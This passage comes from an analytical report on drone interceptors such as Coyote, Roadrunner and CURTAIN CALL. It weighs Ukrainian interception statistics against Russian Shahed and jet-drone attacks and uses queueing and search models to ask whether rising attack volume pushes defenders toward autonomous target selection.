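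Neither test is strong evidence of how often a Coyote fails. Defeating ten drones is less impressive if 30 attacked than if only ten did. The drones were also targets at a test range, and Raytheon chose what to publish.

The ability to return affects control as well as cost. Army Technology reports that operators can recall a Coyote and send it out again. If they launch at a vague radar signal that turns out to be birds, they can bring the aircraft back. Operators of a reusable aircraft can therefore launch before they are sure what the target is and postpone the decision to attack.

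Army Recognition says the Coyote was built to "hunt and disrupt" several small drones in one flight, but the public evidence shows only that it loiters, not that it hunts in the sense used here. A radar finds the targets, and operators control the Coyote's launch and return. The evidence is less clear about what happens within a swarm. An operator might order an attack on a group of ten drones and let the software decide which to disable first. Under the American directive, this would still count as human selection. If more drones joined the group during the attack, the Coyote could disable aircraft the operator never chose. A microwave weapon might also affect a friendly drone in its beam.

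Anduril's Roadrunner uses the same idea with a faster aircraft. Unveiled in December 2023, it is a twin-jet drone that takes off and lands vertically. One version, the Roadrunner-M, carries an explosive warhead. If the operator decides not to attack, it can return, land, refuel and fly again. Anduril says this lets operators launch one to inspect a possible threat that nobody has identified yet.

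Like the Coyote, the Roadrunner can wait in the air without hunting autonomously. Anduril describes one operator supervising several Roadrunners, so it is unclear how much time that person has for each attack.

### Launching from aircraft and boats

A carrier can greatly shorten an interceptor's flight by waiting closer to the attackers' route, which enlarges the area the interceptor can reach. An interceptor with a 25 km range covers about 1,960 km² from a fixed site. Launched from an aircraft patrolling a 100 km line, it could reach targets anywhere in about 6,960 km², though not all of that area at any one moment.

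General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, announced in May 2026 that one had shot down aerial targets with laser-guided rockets, according to Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026). The rockets cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, about as much as a Shahed, whereas American fighters had been using missiles that cost around a million dollars. An MQ-9 can stay up for most of a day, far longer than a 358. But its remote crew selects the targets by pointing a laser at them, and the rocket steers toward the spot the laser hits.

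The number of Reapers lost over the Strait of Hormuz also shows where this would not work. A $29 million aircraft is a good carrier over friendly territory, where the only enemy aircraft are Shaheds, but not within range of a 358 missile.

The German company Alpine Eagle is developing a cheaper arrangement called Sentinel, in which larger drones carry sensors and smaller interceptors. Putting the radar in the air addresses a problem that Ukrainian crews have with Shaheds flying at 100 m. Over flat ground, the curvature of the Earth limits how far a radar can detect a target:

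d = 4.12 × (√h + √t)

Here d is the distance in kilometers, and h and t are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. An antenna 10 m above the ground could detect a Shahed flying at 100 m from up to 54 km away. From 1,000 m, the limit rises to about 171 km. A radar small enough for a drone would probably lack the power to detect a Shahed at anywhere near that distance, so the practical benefit of height is that fewer hills and trees block the radar's view.

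Carrying the radar and the interceptors on the same aircraft makes autonomous hunting technically easier, because the system no longer needs a cue from the ground. But the carrier can still send its radar picture to an operator, who chooses a target as a MaXon operator does.

Unmanned boats could do a similar job on the Black Sea. In December 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said one of its Magura boats had shot down a Russian helicopter with a missile. A boat can wait at sea much longer than a small drone can wait in the air. But it needs a dependable link for people to control what it launches, as do Wild Hornets' planned air-launched interceptors.

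### What CURTAIN CALL tested

US Africa Command has been developing CURTAIN CALL, a system that launches a group of small drones as a protective "curtain" around troops. According to the command's own account, *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* (Weiler, 2026), the drones stay on the ground until an attack. Cameras and other sensors detect a threat and alert an operator, who decides whether to launch.

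The second test ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The team compared an attack by one drone with a coordinated attack by several. It also checked communication with the defensive swarm, how quickly the swarm reacted to information about incoming drones, and whether it launched as soon as an operator approved. Weiler reports that the system tracked the threats and responded faster than in earlier tests, but gives no times.

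CURTAIN CALL does not loiter or hunt autonomously. Africa Command's account supports only the claim that the system's sensors can follow several attackers at once and direct a swarm toward them after a person approves. Army Recognition's *U.S. AFRICOM Tests CURTAIN CALL Drone Swarms to Defeat Coordinated UAV Attacks* calls the drones autonomous interceptors and says the test showed that the system can "defeat" drone attacks, but the command released no count of successful interceptions (DroneXL, 2026).

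### The six limits compared

Of the weapons in the table, only the 358 and 359 appear to search for targets on their own. "Unknown" means that no reliable figure or description is publicly available.

| Limit | 358 and 359 | Coyote Block 3NK | Roadrunner-M | MQ-9 with guided rockets | CURTAIN CALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it may act | An area its crew sets, up to 150 km away | Unknown | Unknown | Wherever its crew flies it | Close to the troops it protects |
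| For how long | 30–60 minutes | Unknown | Unknown | Most of a day | Unknown |
| Kinds of target | Drones and helicopters, but how it recognizes them is unknown | Drones, including swarms | Drones and larger aircraft | Shahed-type drones | Drones, alone or in groups |
| Who selects the target | The software, according to a US official, though some versions may let an operator choose | Apparently the operator, using radar data | The operator | The remote crew | The operator |
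| Attack again or choose another | Unknown after a miss | Can attack several drones in one flight, but whether each needs approval is unknown | Unknown after a miss | Yes, and the crew decides each time | Unknown |
| Recall | Unknown | Yes | Yes, until it attacks | The crew can hold fire, but not call back a rocket | Unknown after launch |
| Loiters or hunts autonomously | Hunts autonomously, if the official's description is right | Loiters | Loiters | Patrols under a crew's control | Neither |

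## How many drones do interceptor drones stop?

Iran's reports of kills by the 358 missile leave out how many missiles missed. Ukraine publishes far more about its interceptor drones, but its officials use several different measures, so figures such as 30%, 70% and 95% are hard to compare.

### Different measures of the same night

Suppose Russia launches 100 drones. Interceptor crews fly 120 sorties and shoot down 30 of them, aircraft and guns shoot down another 30, jamming brings down 20, and the last 20 get through.

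| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interception rate, with jamming | 80 of 100 launched | 80% |
| Interception rate, without jamming | 60 of 100 launched | 60% |
| Interceptors' share of kills, with jamming | 30 of 80 stopped | 37.5% |
| Interceptors' share of kills, without jamming | 30 of 60 shot down | 50% |
| Success per sortie | 30 of 120 flights | 25% |

The interception rate covers all of the defender's weapons, so interceptors could make a larger share of the kills without changing it. For instance, they might shoot down 45 drones on a night when aircraft and guns shot down only 15, giving interceptors 75% of the kills. Their share also depends on whether officials count small drones destroyed near the front. If soldiers there destroyed 900 that day and officials included them, the interceptors' share would fall to about 5%.

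### From doubts to 30% of kills

In early October 2025, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said interceptor drones made most interceptions of Shahed-type drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine's interceptor drones from blocking out Russia's Shaheds*. The article also describes serious problems: autumn cloud made targets hard to see, and pilots still flew nearly every interceptor by hand. On 26 October, drones from a fairly small attack hit two apartment buildings in Kyiv, killing three people and injuring 32.

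Ukraine expected to build 500 to 800 interceptors a day that November, but it had not yet connected them to a common air defense system or trained enough crews. Yuriy Kasianov, who had led a long-range drone team, thought interceptors could never defend effectively against Shaheds because each one needs an experienced operator, a team and a radar station.

Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Air Force said that interceptors accounted for 30% of destroyed aerial targets by late February 2026 (quoted in Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). He said production and integration were no longer problems, but staffing was. Kasianov was therefore right about the crews but too pessimistic about what they could achieve.

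The share was "most" in October but 30% in February, even though Ukraine had more interceptors by then. The two officers probably counted different sets of drones, which can change the share greatly. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defenses down over 30,000 aerial targets in February* lists 3,238 Shahed-type drones, 682 reconnaissance drones and 26,008 drones of other types, most of them presumably small ones near the front. Thirty percent of that total would be about 9,000 kills, but interceptors flew only about 6,300 sorties that month and destroyed just over 1,500 drones "of various types", according to figures from Syrskyi in Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*.

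Those 1,500 kills are 5% of everything Ukraine destroyed. If none of the 1,500 was a small front-line model, they would be 38% of the Shahed-type and reconnaissance drones destroyed. Cherevashenko's 30% therefore makes sense only as a share of the larger drones.

Syrskyi's figures also give a success rate of about 24% per sortie, or one kill for roughly every four flights. The total presumably includes flights on which the crew never found a target, so pilots probably miss fewer than three of every four drones they attack. Even if every flight used up a $2,300 Sting, a kill would cost less than $10,000, well below the price of a Shahed. Crew time is a bigger concern. At ten minutes a flight, a multicopter pilot would fly for about 42 minutes per kill.

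Interceptor drones accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds destroyed around Kyiv in February. That share was higher than in the country as a whole, which suggests that interceptors do best where Ukraine has concentrated crews and radars.

### Growth in the spring

*A war of drones* reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% in March, which would bring them to roughly 9,800. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026) gives a rare breakdown by type of force for April. "Small" air defense, which includes interceptor crews and helicopters, shot down more than 2,100 targets that month. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch that specializes in drones, shot down almost 950 of them, including 670 Shahed-type drones. Helicopters shot down more than 500.

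Syrskyi also said the Unmanned Systems Forces "shoot down and jam" more than half of Russian drones. Their 950 kills were only 45% of the small air defense total, which excludes drones destroyed by missiles or fighters. His claim can be right only if they stopped many of the drones by jamming or if he was counting other drones as well.

In May, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, said interceptor drones' share of downed Shaheds had doubled in four months. Ukrinform's headline, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, misstates his claim, since an interception rate above 50% cannot double. Fedorov wanted a stable interception rate of 95%.

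He added that Russian launches had grown by 35% and interceptor deliveries by a factor of 2.6. If Ukraine's overall interception rate stayed about the same, then with 35% more launches and a doubled share of kills, interceptors downed 2.7 times as many drones, which almost matches the growth in deliveries. Ukraine was apparently getting more kills because it had more interceptors, while kills per interceptor barely changed.

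The total for the spring is less certain. *A war of drones* reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. That looks too low as a total for 2026, because SkyFall claimed that the P1-SUN alone had destroyed more than 3,000 Shaheds that year, which would leave few kills for the Sting and other models. The 3,500 may cover only May, or SkyFall's count may be too high.

### When the jets arrived

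*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine was close to managing ordinary Shaheds when Russia began sending more jet-powered drones, and that existing defenses did not adapt easily. Weekly counts in *A war of drones* show that the gap between drones launched and drones shot down began to widen in June.

ISW estimates that Ukraine intercepted around 50 to 60% of jet-powered drones that summer (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026*, 2026). President Zelensky gave a similar figure for September, about 55% of 2,730 (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). At that rate, about 1,230 got through that month.

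### October 2026

The General Staff reported that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October and that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, or 75%. Ukraine stopped 89% of the propeller versions and 66% of the jets, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine. The announcement doesn't include the number of jets, but if j is their share of launches, then:

0.66 × j + 0.89 × (1 − j) = 4,859 / 6,473

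This gives j ≈ 0.61, or about 3,920 jets. Because the General Staff rounded its percentages, the true share could be between 58 and 63%. About 1,330 jets and 280 propeller drones got through, so jets made up more than four-fifths of the drones Ukraine failed to stop. Slightly more jets got through than in September, even though the interception rate had risen by 11 percentage points, because Russia launched so many more of them.

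Other counts only partly support the 61% figure. It is close to August's 56%, and jets made up nearly 60% of launches in the General Staff's own figures for 22–28 November. But Owl Insight, which adds up the Air Force's daily reports, counted 2,809 jets among November's 6,421 drones, or 44%. The General Staff counted 1,126 jets in that one week, equal to 40% of Owl Insight's jet total for the month. Either the week was exceptional or the General Staff counts more jets than Owl Insight does, perhaps because Owl Insight leaves out daytime attacks.

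Single nights do little to settle this because the share of jets varies widely between them. Jets made up 46 of 130 drones (35%) on 7 October (Vivdych, 2026, *Fewer targets, more waves*) and 52 of 77 (68%) in an attack in early December (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

Sources also disagree on the overall October rate. The Air Force's daily reports add up to 6,158 drones launched and 5,169 intercepted, which is 84% rather than 75%. ISW notes that the Air Force also counts decoys and other drone types, but says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Decoys alone can't explain it, because including them should make the Air Force's total larger than the General Staff's, and it is smaller.

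A different mix of jets and propeller drones can't explain it either. At the General Staff's rates of 66% for jets and 89% for propeller drones, an overall rate of 84% would mean that jets made up only about 22% of launches, far below their share in any of the monthly counts. The Air Force must therefore be recording a higher success rate for at least one of the two types, probably jets, since the ISW analysis of the Starlink disruption put the share of jets intercepted at 74 to 77%.

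### November and early December

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that interception of jets improved further in November, even though new Starshield speed restrictions again hampered helicopter crews and jet interceptors. The weekly figures below come from *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua that uses General Staff data.

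| Period | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped | All drones stopped | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 50–60% | – | – | ISW, in Critical Threats |
| September | About 55% | – | – | Zelensky, in Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | 75% | General Staff |
| October | – | – | 84% | Air Force daily reports, in Critical Threats |
| November, nights | 73% | 89% | 82% | Air Force daily reports, in Owl Insight |
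| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% | 83% | General Staff, in h.ua |
| Early December | At least 80% | 95–100% | – | Commander-in-chief, in Fenbert |

The 89% for other drones in November is calculated from Owl Insight's totals. The early December row comes from a press conference on 6 December, where Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor, said the result for ordinary Shaheds depends on the weather. He called the 20% of jets that still get through "a bloody awful situation".

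The trend is more reliable than any single row. September's 55% and November's 73% were counted differently, but the General Staff's figures also rose between October and late November. On some nights the rate was much higher than the average for that period. NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) cites a Ukrainian aviation expert who put it at a record 82% for 7 October. If this refers to the attack with 46 jets, Ukraine shot down 38 of them, and one more miss would have lowered the rate by two points.

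The gap between jets and other drones may also be narrower than it looks. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) cites General Staff figures for late November, writing that Ukraine "shot down" 77% of jets and "neutralized" 91% of other drones. "Neutralized" includes jamming, whereas the 77% excludes any jets that Ukraine jammed.

Manufacturers' claims are harder to reconcile with other figures. General Cherry said its Bullet interceptor destroyed 1,200 Shaheds in the month to late November, according to Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026). The company also said the Bullet had a 36.75% share among anti-Shahed interceptors. If that is a share of kills, all interceptors together destroyed about 3,270 drones. Owl Insight's figures imply that all Ukrainian weapons combined stopped about 3,220 propeller drones and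 decoys at night in November. Interceptors would have had to destroy nearly all of those, or many jet-powered or daytime drones as well. The percentage may instead refer to purchases or flights.

### How Russia has responded

The switch to jets has reduced interception rates the most, but Russia has also changed how its drones fly. In March 2026, Syrskyi described flying Shaheds at extremely low altitude as a new tactic, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (2026). Kryzhanivska reports that the jets fly higher than the older models, so interceptors take longer to climb to them.

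The General Staff adds that Russia keeps changing routes and mixes strike drones with decoys and missiles. At February's success rate, a crew would need about four flights to bring down a $2,500 decoy. If it lost a Sting on every flight, Ukraine would spend nearly four times what the decoy cost.

ISW thinks some jet drones could also slip past acoustic sensors by making their final approach silently (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). An adviser to Zelensky denied a rumor that the drones carry an extra electric motor for this. If they instead shut down the engine and glide, they would also give off less heat, making them harder for an interceptor's thermal camera to detect.

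Other countermeasures directly target interceptors. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* describes reconnaissance drones that detect an approaching interceptor's video signal and turn on a jammer. In September 2026, Ukrainian soldiers found a net gun on a Knyaz Veshchiy Oleg reconnaissance drone, and a video released the next day showed a Supercam, another reconnaissance model, using one.

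None of these reports describes a Shahed fitted with a net gun, though some Shaheds already use rear-facing cameras to evade interceptors. The signal detector would be useless against an interceptor that stopped sending video and homed in by itself for the last few seconds.

### How much credit interceptor drones deserve

Drapatyi's figures imply that interceptor drones stop fewer than half of jet-powered drones. He said that F-16 fighters down 40% of them. If he meant 40% of those launched, and Ukraine stops 80% of launches, then all other defenses, including interceptor drones, stop the remaining 40%. If he meant 40% of those shot down, F-16s stop 32% of launches and everything else stops 48%.

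Their contribution is probably well below that limit, because MiG and Mirage fighters, missiles, mobile gun crews and jamming also account for part of the remainder. *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that fighters, gun crews and interceptor drones all contributed when Ukraine stopped up to 80% of jet drones in some October attacks. ISW says only that Ukraine's greater production of jet-powered interceptors "may in part explain" October's improvement. Drapatyi also said that Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and MiGs, so the interception rate could fall again even if interceptor drones keep improving.

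Interceptors account for a larger share of kills against propeller drones. That share was about 30% in late February and rising, so it was probably lower in January. Fedorov reported in May that the share was twice January's, which would put it below 60% if he and Cherevashenko were counting roughly the same drones.

Even an accurate figure for the interceptors' share of kills wouldn't show how many drones would have got through without them. A gun crew or a helicopter might have shot down some of the same Shaheds later. But each Shahed that an interceptor destroys also frees the other defenses to engage other targets.

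The arrival of jet-powered drones gives a rough test of how much interceptor drones matter, because most interceptors could not catch them. Ukraine stopped about 55% of jet-powered drones in September and 89% of propeller drones in October. Some of that 34-point gap has other causes, since jet-powered drones also outrun helicopters and give gunners less time. But Ukraine was using its fighter aircraft heavily against them, which would have made the gap smaller. The comparison is good evidence that interceptors make a substantial difference, but it can't show exactly how much.

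All of these interception figures come from Ukrainian officials or manufacturers. ISW, Owl Insight and *A war of drones* can compare the counts with one another, but they don't independently confirm each kill. Exaggeration seems unlikely to explain the whole record, because the General Staff's October rate was lower than the Air Force's and Zelensky publicized a poor result for September. Officials asking allies for missiles may even have a reason to stress how many drones get through.

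Civilian deaths are a more independent measure of harm, though they also include people killed by missiles and other weapons. According to United Nations figures that Fenbert cites, 95% more civilians were killed in October 2026 than a year earlier, even though Ukraine was by then stopping a larger share of jets than in the summer.

### Piloted and automated interceptions

The national figures don't separate automated interceptions from piloted ones. Software had guided at most a few percent of SkyFall's interceptions by June 2026, so human pilots probably account for most of the growth in kills up to that spring. Automation may have contributed more to the autumn recovery, but faster interceptors and heavier use of fighters could also explain it.

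Ukraine has not published a comparison of success per sortie for piloted and automated interceptors against the same type of drone in similar weather. Such a comparison would be useful, and Ukraine may already have the data for it. Fedorov said that after every large attack, the military reviews each drone's flight path, where Ukraine intercepted it and why some targets got through.

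## Does a rising number of attackers push defenders toward autonomous hunting?

Ukraine met the growth in Russian attacks mainly by building more interceptors and training more people to fly them. Some people who develop or study these weapons doubt that this can continue. They argue that once enough drones arrive together, people can't deal with them one at a time, so software will have to select the targets and interceptors will have to be in the air already.

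### The argument from volume

A pilot can fly only one interceptor at a time, so twice as many attackers require about twice as many pilots. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* calls this a problem of arithmetic, because an operator can engage only a limited number of targets a minute and an attacker can send more. If software does the flying, human approval becomes the next bottleneck. DroneXL (2026) raises the question of what will happen to that approval when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can authorize attacks on them. Interceptors also need minutes to reach a target, which is a reason to keep them waiting in the air. If these points all hold, a rising number of attackers pushes defenders toward autonomous hunting.

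Most proponents accept only some of the steps. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, told DroneXL that he expects walls of interceptors that launch without pilots when radar detects an attack. Because radar would cue them, these interceptors wouldn't need to search. Marc Lange argues in Tech Wars' *Off the Trigger* (2026) that pilots are the bottleneck and that whoever first removes the human affordably, while still hitting the target, will set the price of what comes next. Lange helps run a program that includes a company whose autonomy equipment flew in the MaXon test, so he has an interest in the answer.

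Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology incubator, comes closest to making the whole argument. He told The War Zone in May 2026 (*Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*) that Ukraine mostly keeps people "on the loop" rather than in it. He said this hits Shaheds much more effectively than waiting for a person to decide, but gave no figures. He also said that when Shaheds come in over the Black Sea, plane-like interceptors fly for hours like loitering munitions and destroy a Shahed when they find one.

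Pilots were still flying nearly all of SkyFall's interceptions that spring, so "mostly" can't describe all Ukrainian interceptions. The word is also hard to reconcile with the defense ministry's rule that people must verify targets in the final stages, unless watching the video counts as verification. Hrytseniuk didn't say whether software or a person selects the Shahed that a waiting interceptor finds.

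Other engineers at Brave1 have the more modest goal of letting one operator oversee several interceptors while people keep control of targeting, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. Pettyjohn and Campbell also expect large attacks to overwhelm American operators, but they mainly recommend software that speeds up identification and the assignment of weapons, along with microwave weapons, guns and cheap rockets.

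### How many drones can ten crews handle?

A formula from telephone engineering shows how quickly crews run out. The Erlang loss formula gives the share of callers who find every line busy, and it works equally well for drones that arrive while every crew is busy:

B = (aᵐ / m!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ/m!)

Here m is the number of crews, and a is the average number of drones that arrive in the time a crew needs for one target. B is the share of drones that no crew engages. The inputs below are illustrative. If 60 drones arrive per hour and each takes a crew ten minutes, then a is 10. Ten crews have just enough time on average, but drones arrive irregularly, so some come while every crew is busy and others while crews are idle.

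| Drones per hour | Crew time per drone | Share that ten crews don't engage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 minutes | 21% |
| 120 | 10 minutes | 54% |
| 120 | 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| 300 | 2 minutes | 21% |
| 600 | 2 minutes | 54% |

When an attack doubles from 60 to 120 drones an hour, the share that gets past the crews more than doubles. This is the strongest part of the argument that rising numbers push defenders toward autonomous hunting. But if crews spent only two minutes on each target, almost no drones would get through at 120 an hour, and a person would still select every target. Crews could plausibly work that fast if software flew the interceptor and the operator only chose the target, checked the video and moved on. Without that automation, the defender would need about 31 crews to stop as many drones.

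Crews also miss fewer drones when they share targets. If 60 drones an hour split evenly among ten sites, each with one crew that can't help the others, the crews miss half of the drones. If any crew can take any drone, as remote control may allow, they miss 21%. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2022) likewise found that ships let fewer missiles through when they shared targets than when each ship guarded one direction.

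The simple formula treats a drone as lost if no crew is free when it arrives. Ma and colleagues more realistically assume that a crew can still engage a missile once it becomes free, as long as the missile remains in range. A propeller-driven Shahed takes about eight minutes to fly 25 km, so a crew that is busy at first may still have time to engage it. A jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h covers the same distance in less than four minutes.

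The formula also assumes that drones arrive independently. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, said that drones launched together spread out over a 200 km flight, which gives defenders time to react (Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). Off Odesa, however, up to 50 may approach within 30 seconds. If each drone took two minutes of a crew's time, ten crews could engage about 40 of 50 propeller drones, but only about 20 of 50 jets. If assigning an interceptor took ten seconds, ten operators could assign one to every drone in under a minute.

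Leaving out misses is a more serious omission. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports a success rate above 60% for interceptor missions, compared with the 24% per flight implied by Syrskyi's February figures. The council may be leaving out flights that never found a target. If 120 attacking drones arrive each hour, and crews spend two minutes on each attempt and keep trying until they hit, a 60% success rate raises the share of drones that no crew is free to engage from 0.5% to about 7%. A 24% success rate raises it to 46%. So automation that cuts crew time per attempt to a fifth saves no crew time if the automated interceptor needs five times as many attempts.

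More elaborate models don't remove this uncertainty. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates 50 attackers against up to 70 defenders, and the number of defenders needed depends partly on how the model represents losses.

### When would approval become the bottleneck?

DroneXL's example of an extreme attack is 2,000 drones in one night, or one every 14 seconds over eight hours. If ten operators only select targets and software does everything else, they would have time to consider all but 0.7% of the drones, according to the Erlang formula, even if each decision took a full minute.

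The answer changes if all 2,000 drones arrive within an hour. The operators then miss about 3% of them if each decision takes ten seconds, and 71% if it takes a minute. Human selection becomes a bottleneck when an attack is very large and very concentrated and each decision needs careful thought. For comparison, the record attack of May 2026 averaged about 60 drones an hour across Ukraine, although many more must have arrived in the busiest hours and regions.

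Operators could also select groups of targets, as the American directive allows. If 50 Shaheds fly in one column and a person has identified them, a single order could cover them all. This works less well when friendly interceptors are flying among them.

### How often would a patrol find a target?

Saving crew time doesn't require an interceptor to search. To see what searching adds, suppose an interceptor patrols without a cue. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on submarine hunting in the Second World War, derived a formula for the chance that a randomly moving searcher finds a given target:

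P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

W is the width of the searcher's view, v its speed, t the search time and A the area. An interceptor with a view 1.2 km wide, flying at 100 km/h for 15 minutes, sweeps 30 km². In an area of 1,000 km², its chance of finding a particular drone is about 3%.

These inputs are also illustrative, and the assumed view is generous. SkyFall's P1-SUN Long can detect a target from up to 800 m, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). At that distance, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 920 m, which would lower the chance to 2.3%.

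A defender would need about 77 such patrols for a 90% chance of finding one particular drone. If none of the interceptors could land safely, the patrols would cost about $177,000 at $2,300 each, more than twice the highest price quoted earlier for a propeller-driven Shahed. If a cue narrows the search to a circle of 1 km radius, one interceptor has a 72% chance of finding the drone within two minutes. Without a cue, extending its patrol of the full 1,000 km² to 70 minutes would raise its chance only to 13%.

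The formula understates the searcher's chance of detection because it treats the target as slow. A Shahed flies faster than this patrol and would sometimes fly into the camera's view. Allowing for that raises the chance to about 6% for a drone that stays in the area for all 15 minutes. *A Mathematical Model for Calculating Non-Detection Probability of a Random Tour Target* (Abd El-Fadeel, 1985) found that Koopman's formula suits targets that fly long straight legs better than targets that keep turning, so it is a reasonable fit for a Shahed in transit.

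The formula also omits factors that help the Shahed. It treats the sky as flat, but Shaheds fly anywhere from 100 m to several kilometers up, and a camera sees only part of that range. After finding a Shahed, the interceptor still has to catch it. In cloud, W could fall almost to zero.

Large attacks make searching more productive, which supports the argument that volume favors hunting. If 120 propeller drones an hour cross the same 1,000 km², about 20 are there at any moment, and a patrol has about a 45% chance of finding at least one. But each drone still has a 97% chance of escaping that patrol, and an interceptor with one warhead can stop only one drone.

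Geography can make searching worthwhile even when attacks are small. If drones have to cross a line 5 km long, five interceptors flying side by side, each with a view 1.2 km wide, could watch all of it without a cue. This might work in a narrow coastal approach or mountain valley, if the interceptors can stay up for hours and the attackers can't easily go around.

### Numbers or speed?

Ukraine's record roughly separates the effect of numbers from the effect of speed. In May 2026, when Russia's attacks were largest and most of its drones still had propellers, Ukraine stopped 7,476 of 8,150 drones (about 92%), according to Tech Wars, and about 670 got through. In October, Russia launched fewer drones, 6,473 by the General Staff's count, but most were jets, and about 1,610 got through.

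The two counts cover different kinds of drone, so the size of the change is uncertain. But even by the Air Force's more favorable figures, 989 drones got through in October, more than before, although fewer attacked.

The record attack in May is further evidence. Hrytseniuk told The War Zone that Ukraine hit 97% of more than 1,300 Shaheds in 24 hours, citing the country's air defense command. That rate was above the average for the month. By June, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, was saying that attacks were still growing and defenses were still improving. Larger attacks still matter, because Ukraine kept pace only by greatly increasing its supply of interceptors.

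The difference also appears within a single week. By Vivdych's count, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones or stop roughly 70 other drones from 22 to 28 November. Jets made up nearly 60% of the launches and about 78% of the misses. Both types faced the same overall defenses that week, so the total number of drones can't explain the gap.

An interceptor should be at least 25% faster than its target, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*, which means flying at least 500 km/h against a jet at 400 km/h. In June 2026, a Ukrainian squadron commander with the call sign Ramzes gave the example of an interceptor flying at 310 km/h behind a drone flying at 300 km/h. If the interceptor starts 2 km behind, it needs 12 minutes and 62 km to catch up, and its battery runs out first.

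Letting software select the target wouldn't make that interceptor faster. General Cherry and a partner have instead added a chemical booster to the Bullet for chasing jets, Tech Wars reports. Fast targets are a reason to launch before they arrive, because an interceptor launched late may never catch up. An interceptor already circling ahead of a jet avoids the chase, but radar can still cue it and an operator can still choose its target. A target's speed is therefore a much stronger reason for loitering than for independent search.

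Weather limits all these options. Ramzes said his crews bring down almost every wave in clear conditions, but nearly all Shaheds can get through when they fly in cloud. He added that automatic guidance doesn't guarantee finding them. A patrolling interceptor with the same camera would have the same trouble, and it would have no radar cue.

### Jamming, radar gaps and radio silence

Jamming gives defenders a better reason to let software select targets. When the radio link fails, nobody can approve an attack, no matter how few drones are attacking. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted Russian V2U attack drones and found a computer capable of running AI software but no communication parts for operator control. The drones also appeared to select targets independently. CSIS concludes that Russia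 has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, in areas where links are unreliable.

An interceptor with a cue has less need for this kind of autonomy, because an operator can select its target before launch. An operator can't do that for an interceptor that takes off before there is any target. If that interceptor loses its link, it must either select a target itself or abandon the attack. Jamming combined with loitering is therefore a much stronger reason for autonomous hunting than jamming alone.

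Jamming doesn't always defeat interceptors that depend on a link. Ukraine's 82nd Air Assault Brigade brought down two new Russian reconnaissance drones despite electronic warfare, according to Militarnyi's *82nd Air Assault Brigade Shoots Down Two Russian Ayaks V300 Reconnaissance UAVs* (2026). Two successes aren't enough to estimate how often such attempts fail.

Gaps in radar coverage can contribute to losses that seem to result from numbers alone. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* reports that Ukraine first lost a Patriot system when 75 Gerans in succession overwhelmed it, and attributes the problem partly to tracking. The Gerans flew below the radar horizon of most sites, so more of them reached their targets than local defenses could handle. Earlier detection would have given other crews a chance to shoot some down along the way.

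A defender can fill such gaps with more sensors or with interceptors that search, but sensors can take a long time to arrive. The wait for one Ukrainian radar model grew from six months to 13 in the half year to mid-2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* (2025). A crew without radar could reasonably use interceptors that search, even if they search poorly, rather than intercept nothing.

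Some defenders have radar but don't want to switch it on because its signal reveals its location. Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026) reports that an Iranian drone destroyed the radar of an American Patriot battery in Bahrain on 21 November 2026. The risk grows when the enemy controls the sky. A weapon that searches with a heat sensor needs no radar signal, but a network of microphones or cameras also works without one. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend investing in long-range passive sensors for this reason. If those sensors become accurate enough to guide an interceptor, defenders will be able to keep their radar off without relying on weapons that search on their own.

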